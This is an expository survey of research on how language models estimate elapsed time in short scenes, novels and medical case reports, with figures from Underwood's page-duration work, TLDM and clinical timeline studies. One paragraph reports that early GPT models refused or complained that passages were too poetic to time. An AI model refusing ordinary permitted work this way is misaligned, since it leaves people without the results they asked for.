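A story can also convey that time felt slow to a character. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, tested whether models judge this as people do. They wrote pairs of short scenes that lasted equally long and asked which felt longer. In one pair, Emily spends an evening doing household jobs in one scene and watching the ceiling fan spin in the other. Psychologists have found that long empty periods seem longer than busy ones, and 70% of people's answers to this type of question fit that finding. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave answers that fit it 84% of the time on average.

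The researchers tested five such effects, each from the character's point of view and from the reader's. Sixty people showed the predicted effect in seven of the ten combinations. The models showed the same seven effects, but on average they chose the predicted scene about 17 percentage points more often than people did. Most of the effects remained after the researchers removed words that gave the pattern away, such as "boring", so the models were not just responding to those words.

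The models may show stronger effects because they give the most common human answer, rather than because they misjudge how time feels. If 70% of people choose the empty evening, a model that always gives the most common answer will choose it every time. Bao and Srikumar mention this possibility. Such a model would be useful for predicting what most readers think, but a poor guide to how much they disagree.

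### How long the models themselves take

Models are much worse at timing their own work. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (April 2026), GPT-5 and GPT-4o overestimated how long their tasks took by a factor of four to seven. Two smaller open models tended to guess too low, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and their guesses were not clearly related to the actual times.

The same study asked which of two tasks would take longer, using 26 deliberately difficult pairs. In 11 of them, the task that sounded harder took less time. GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of the 11, which suggests that it was judging by difficulty. However, some of the differences were very small, such as 9.4 seconds to write a program and 10.1 to solve a logic puzzle. Estimates made after the work were no better. On longer jobs that involved running programs, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for work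 that had taken ten minutes.

None of this shows that a model doesn't know how long a drive or a meal takes. A model's own speed depends on the computer it runs on, which the prompt doesn't mention.

Models do better when they can see the finished text. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six models two replies to the same question, one much longer than the other. They told the models that a single model had written both at a constant speed, and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. The models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time. The researchers then added false timestamps indicating that the longer reply had taken less time, and counted the answer that fitted the timestamps as correct. The two smallest models got 27% and 48% right, while two models trained to reason at length before answering got at least 98%.

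## How much time passes in whole stories and novels

A reader who can time each event in a story may still not know how much time the whole story covers. The length of Nadia's visit to her brother is easy to work out, because it runs from late morning to supper and the drive takes up most of it. But a novel has thousands of events, many of which overlap or belong to flashbacks, and years may pass between two chapters without the writer mentioning it. The literary scholar Ted Underwood therefore began with a smaller question, how much time passes on one page.

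### Time on a single page

For *Why Literary Time is Measured in Minutes* (2018), Underwood and two graduate students, Sabrina Lee and Jessica Mercado, divided ninety novels from almost three centuries between them. They took 16 passages of about 250 words from each novel and estimated how much time each passage narrated. Four of the passages came from the opening and closing 500 words, and a computer picked the other twelve at random.

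The readers needed rules for awkward cases, such as when a character tells a story. In *Frankenstein*, the monster tells a long story about his past, and a passage from the middle of it could cover the hour or so he spends talking or the month he is describing. The readers counted the month, because the story begins and ends outside the passage. But when a character sums up her childhood in a short speech that begins and ends within the passage, they counted only the minute or two the speech would take.

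All three readers also read the same six novels, and their estimates for the same passages had a correlation of .78, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some disagreements were about how long dinner takes, and others had no right answer. For example, at the start of *Ivanhoe*, Walter Scott describes a twelfth-century forest alongside what remains of it in his own day, and a reader may or may not count the 600 years in between.

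The readers compared durations on a logarithmic scale, as Pan and colleagues did for single events. For averages, this has the further advantage that one long passage can't swamp the rest. Suppose fifteen passages from a novel cover ten minutes each and the sixteenth covers a month, or 43,200 minutes. The ordinary average is about 45 hours, which describes none of them. Averaging the logarithms gives

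(15 × log 10 + log 43,200) ÷ 16 = 1.23

and 10 to the power of 1.23 is about 17 minutes, which is a fair description of a typical page.

Multiplying the 17 minutes by the number of passages doesn't give the total time, though. Sixteen passages of 17 minutes would come to about four and a half hours, but these passages cover more than a month. Underwood also warns against multiplying because the estimate depends on the length of the passage. A page from the middle of the monster's tale covers a month, but a passage long enough to contain the whole tale might cover only the time he spends telling it.

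On average, a page covered several days in the early eighteenth century and about thirty minutes by the early twentieth. That is roughly a hundredfold fall, or 70-fold after giving less weight to openings and endings, which the readers sampled more heavily. The three readers' estimates of the trend agreed closely (r = .96 to .97). Underwood found that the decline began long before Marcel Proust and had levelled off by the time of the modernists. The literary theorist Gérard Genette had thought that novelists kept a fairly steady balance between scenes and summaries until Proust dropped the summaries. Biographies showed no clear fall, although Underwood had fewer of them.

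Knowing when a novel was published therefore helps in estimating how much time passes on an unfamiliar page. The correlation between a novel's publication date and its average pace was −.64, so the date accounts for about 40% of the variance in average pace between novels. But pace also varies enormously between pages of the same novel, and the date doesn't help predict that variation.

### The same question for a program

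A program could get some of these estimates right just by recognising old-fashioned prose. In 2019 Greg Yauney, Underwood and David Mimno used the passages that the three readers had labelled to train a program that only counts words. Its estimates for new passages had a correlation of .35 with those of new readers. The program still reproduced the long trend across thousands of novels, presumably because many of its errors cancelled out.

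Underwood tried general language models on the task in 2023. Underwood, in *Using GPT-4 to measure the passage of time in fiction*, gives the full prompt, which has five steps:

1. Summarise the passage briefly.
2. Reason step by step about how much time it describes. If the writer mentions no time, guess from how long the events would take. Ignore what characters say about the past or future.
3. If the answer is a range, take the midpoint and convert it to minutes.
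4. Report only the number of minutes.
5. Rate the certainty of the estimate as high, moderate or low.

He also wrote replies to four passages for the models to imitate. One passage is from Raymond Chandler's *The Big Sleep*. The detective wakes "the next morning", looks out of a window, drinks two cups of coffee, shaves, showers, dresses and steps outside. In his reply, Underwood reasons that coffee, a shower and dressing take at least an hour, so the passage covers 60 to 90 minutes, with a midpoint of 75. He leaves out the night before because Chandler doesn't describe it, and gives this ambiguity as the reason for low confidence.

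This is the same kind of inference as estimating when Callum left Inverness, with a range of durations in place of the prior. Taking the midpoint works fine when the range is narrow. If a passage could cover anything from an hour to a week, though, the midpoint is three and a half days, while the middle on a logarithmic scale is 13 hours. Since Underwood compared the answers on a logarithmic scale, step 3 probably made the models' estimates too long for the vaguest passages.

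| | Passages | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, new passages and new readers | | .35 |
| Word counts, the original passages | | .49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 483 | .59 |
| GPT-4 | 121 | .68 |
| One reader with another | | .74 |

The .74 is Underwood's later figure for the logarithms of the readers' estimates. He suggests that word counts did better on the original passages because the three readers had compared notes for weeks.

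With only 121 passages, GPT-4's true correlation could be anywhere from about .57 to .77. It may therefore have agreed with the readers as well as they agreed with one another, or no better than GPT-3.5 did. Correlation also doesn't measure constant error, since a model that always doubled the readers' estimates would still have a perfect correlation on the logarithmic scale. Underwood doesn't report how far the answers were from the readers' in minutes.

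In its written reasoning, GPT-4 did follow the rules in at least one difficult case. In a passage from *Jane Eyre*, the narrator remembers something from when she was six and then describes a week of dreams about infants. GPT-4 counted the week and left out the childhood memory, for a total of 10,080 minutes.

Early versions of the prompt often produced refusals or complaints that a passage was too poetic to time, so Underwood told the models twice not to answer "N/A". He admits the refusals may have been right, and that he and his students should perhaps have allowed themselves the same answer. Requiring a number for a passage with no definite duration can lower agreement between sensible readers, or between a reader and a model.

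### Books the model has memorised

Most of the novels Underwood used are well known, and GPT-4 may have been trained on many of them. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested how well GPT-4 knew 571 works of fiction. They hid the only name in each of 100 short passages per book and asked the model to supply it. One of the researchers took the test without looking anything up and got none right. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, but did much worse on most books still in copyright.

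The researchers then compared GPT-4's accuracy on the books it had memorized most and least. Memorization made a large difference when GPT-4 estimated the year a book was first published. Its average error was 0.6 years for the most memorized tenth of the books and 14.5 years for the least memorized tenth.

The effect on estimates of the time passing in a 250-word passage was much less clear. The rank correlation with people's estimates was .50 for the best-known tenth and .27 for the least-known, but with so few passages the difference could be chance. For the top and bottom fifths, the correlations were .47 and .46. In its introduction, *Speak, Memory* lists narrative time among the tasks that GPT models do better on memorised books, but the figures support this only for publication dates. Recognising a book is enough to date it, but each passage has its own duration.

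These correlations are well below the .68 that Underwood got from the same model. Chang and colleagues used different passages, different annotators and a different kind of correlation, so the gap doesn't show that either result is wrong. It does suggest that GPT-4's agreement with readers depends a good deal on the choice of passages and readers.

### Adding up the events

To time a whole story, one could estimate how long each event lasts and add the events up. In 2024, Ocal, Singh and Finlayson, in *Estimating Narrative Durations*, tried this with the kind of pattern mining that produced TacoLM's training data. Their method has three main steps:

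1. A program searches about 13 million sentences from the web and the news for phrases like "walked for 45 minutes", and records the most common duration for each verb.
2. A second program, TLEX, takes a story in which annotators have already marked how the events relate in time, and arranges the events on a single timeline. It sets aside events that didn't happen, such as buying the milk that somebody forgot.
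3. The system picks events that cover the timeline without counting any stretch twice, and adds up their usual durations.

In the story about Nadia, this means adding the drive to the cooking and leaving out her parking if she did it while Tom unpacked, because it would overlap other events. The researchers used the most common duration because a few extreme values would distort an average. Their longest duration for "go", for example, was 40 years. For "walk" they had 54 durations, from three minutes to three days, and the most common was half an hour.

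Nine judges, all students or researchers in language processing, evaluated the system on 15 folktales and 15 news articles. They saw a section of each story with the system's total, and called the total reasonable if it was within roughly 10% of what they thought the true duration was. They accepted about 70% of the totals for folktales but only 28% for news.

In seven of the 15 news articles, the annotated timeline and the mined durations contradicted each other. One article reports that the Pentagon "said today" that it would re-examine whose remains lie in the Tomb of the Unknown. The annotation places the re-examination within the time it took to make this statement. A statement takes seconds, but the re-examination could take weeks or months, so no way of adding up the durations can make the timeline consistent.

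The 70% for folktales may also be too high. The judges saw the system's answer before deciding, so they may have accepted any total that sounded plausible. Two annotators in Pan's study often chose different units of time for a single event, so nine people would be unlikely to agree on the length of a whole tale to within 10%. The system's errors on folktales often involved context. Characters in folktales can walk for days, so half an hour is a poor guess for a walk, and a dragon probably needs longer to seize twelve cows than to seize one.

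The researchers first asked judges how much time passes in whole folktales, and the answers ranged from one day to 751 years, 3 weeks, 3 hours and 15 minutes. Lines such as "They lived happily ever after" can add anything from no time to a lifetime, so the researchers had to trim the folktales before the test. Estimating the total time in a story therefore requires first deciding where the story starts and stops.

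Estimating how much time passes in a whole story also requires spotting flashbacks, so that a program doesn't add the years of a remembered childhood to an afternoon's conversation. Piper and Bagga (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse*, asked GPT-4 whether passages told events out of order, and its answers matched the majority of three trained annotators every time. But they tested only ten passages, and few of those may have contained a flashback. All three annotators agreed on seven of the ten.

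### Whole novels

*What time is it?* (2020) compared a model's estimates of the time of day throughout *The Great Gatsby* with those of two annotators. On average, the annotators differed by 1.85 hours, and the model's estimate was 2.62 hours from the nearer annotator's. A random guess would be about six hours off a single annotator's answer, so the model did better than chance. The comparison with the annotators favors the model, however, because its error was measured from the nearer of two answers, while each annotator was compared with only one.

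Annotating one novel like this is slow, and annotating dozens would be expensive. In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2026) describe TLDM, a test that avoids the expense by comparing a model with itself. They took forty English-language novels from Project Gutenberg, averaging 27 chapters, and asked seven models from 2025 to summarise each novel, give each character's last known location, and say how much time had passed.

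For the question about time, the researchers also asked the model about each chapter separately and added up its answers. They compared this sum with the model's estimate for the whole novel and turned the difference into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two matched. There were no human answers.

The table gives scores from Hamilton and colleagues' May 2025 preprint for the four models that could take in the longest novels. It groups the novels by length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. These novels average about 1.3 tokens per word.

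| Approximate length | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25,000 words | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 25,000 to 49,000 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 49,000 to 98,000 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Over 98,000 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Estimates paired at random | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

On the longest novels, GPT-4.1 scored little better than unrelated estimates would have, while Llama and Gemini did as well as they had on the shortest. The researchers conclude that none of the seven models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens (about 49,000 words), but the scores for time don't show this. Their evidence comes mainly from the other two questions, especially the one about where the characters end up. Each figure in the table averages only ten novels, so one or two odd estimates could change it noticeably.

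A more serious problem appeared when the researchers gave the models only a novel's title and author. Scores on summaries fell by about a third and scores on locations fell almost to zero, but the time scores were equivalent to those with the full text. The models might have remembered some of the books, but that seems unlikely for many of the forty, which include *Frank Reade, Jr., Fighting the Terror of the Coast* and *The Story of a China Cat*. More probably, the models guessed from the title, the author and the chapter number at which the prompt told them to stop. Like the test that hid TRACIE's stories, this one shows how much of a score a model can get without reading, which for time was apparently all of it.

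The researchers also shuffled the chapters, which made no consistent difference to the time scores. This is less surprising, because a model that roughly added up the time in each chapter would do equally well with the chapters in any order, even if it didn't follow the story.

The sum of the chapter estimates can also be far from the time the whole novel covers. If two chapters each cover a day, with ten years between them, the novel covers ten years but the sum is two days. A model that answered "ten years" would score close to zero, while "two days" would get full marks. The sum can also be too long. If two chapters follow different characters through the same week, it is two weeks, when the right answer is one.

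GPT-4.1's fall from 0.58 to 0.38 therefore has at least two possible explanations. It may have tracked time poorly in the longest novels, or it may have allowed for gaps and overlaps that the sum ignores, which long novels have more room for. The test can't separate the two without human answers. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack true answers, which they say are expensive to get for whole novels.

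Estimates of elapsed time would be easy to check for some novels because the writer gives the total. At the end of *The Big Sleep*, the detective rings a doorbell and remarks that he first rang it five days earlier. Researchers could compare models' estimates with the totals in such novels, but they would also need to test the models with only the title, since a famous book's plot may be in the training data.

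### Medical cases

Doctors publish *case reports*, which tell the story of one patient from the first symptom to recovery or death. These reports often state times outright, though usually relative to another event, as in "on day 3 of hospitalization". In *PMOA-TTS*, Noroozizadeh, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn 124,699 case reports into timelines with more than 5.6 million dated events.

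The models set the patient's admission at zero and dated everything else in hours before or after it. If a patient arrives with a three-day history of fever, the fever gets a time of −72. Each event has a single time, which is the start time for events that last a while. The clinical annotators in Leeuwenberg and Moens's work also marked the earliest and latest plausible times, but these timelines don't include that range.

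To check the timelines, the researchers compared them with timelines that physicians had made for 20 of the cases. They measured *concordance*, the share of pairs of events that the model puts in the right order, leaving out pairs with the same time. Guessing would score about 0.5. In the median case, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 0.96. Concordance doesn't measure how far off the times are. If a fever began 72 hours before admission and a model puts it at 48, the order can still be right even though the time is off by a day. DeepSeek-R1 gave more accurate times than Llama, though its concordance was slightly lower.

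A companion study, *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs* (Noroozizadeh and Weiss, 2025), used cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians annotated 40 reports containing 3,229 events, and the study now includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.

| | Clinicians' events found | Median concordance | Median error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.965 | 4 hours |
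| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 0.892 | 16 hours |
| Llama 3.3 | 76% | 0.908 | 24 hours |
| Llama 3.1, small version | 53% | 0.856 | 84 hours |

Concordance and the error in time cover only the events a model found, so a model can score better by finding only the easy ones. Llama 3.3's concordance rose from 0.908 to 0.940 when the researchers removed the worked examples from its prompt, but the share of events it found fell from 76% to 64%. GPT-5's results are more convincing because it found the most events and dated them best.

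Two clinicians independently annotated five further reports. Their concordance was 0.912, and only 68% of one's events matched the other's. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 against the two clinicians, slightly below the clinicians' 0.912. GPT-5's 0.965 is higher than the clinicians' figure, but it comes from different reports, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 dates events more reliably than a clinician.

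Models did much worse on 20 hospital discharge summaries, with concordances around 0.75, and found fewer than half of the events. The researchers attribute this partly to the annotations, which other researchers had made. The annotators often marked isolated abbreviations and fragments of phrases, whereas the models looked for complete findings.

The models seldom invented events. Noroozizadeh and Weiss checked 1,517 events that DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 had extracted from ten reports and found none without support in the text. The more common mistake was to give a real event the wrong time, especially when the time took more than one step to work out. For example, if a rash appeared three days before a clinic visit, and the visit was a week before admission, the rash appeared 240 hours before admission, but a model that misses the second step puts it at 72 hours before.

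In both studies, models dated events near hospital admission well but did worse on events months or years away. A doctor can probably rely on the better models for what happened on the first night in hospital. They are less reliable for the length of the whole illness, which may have begun long before admission.
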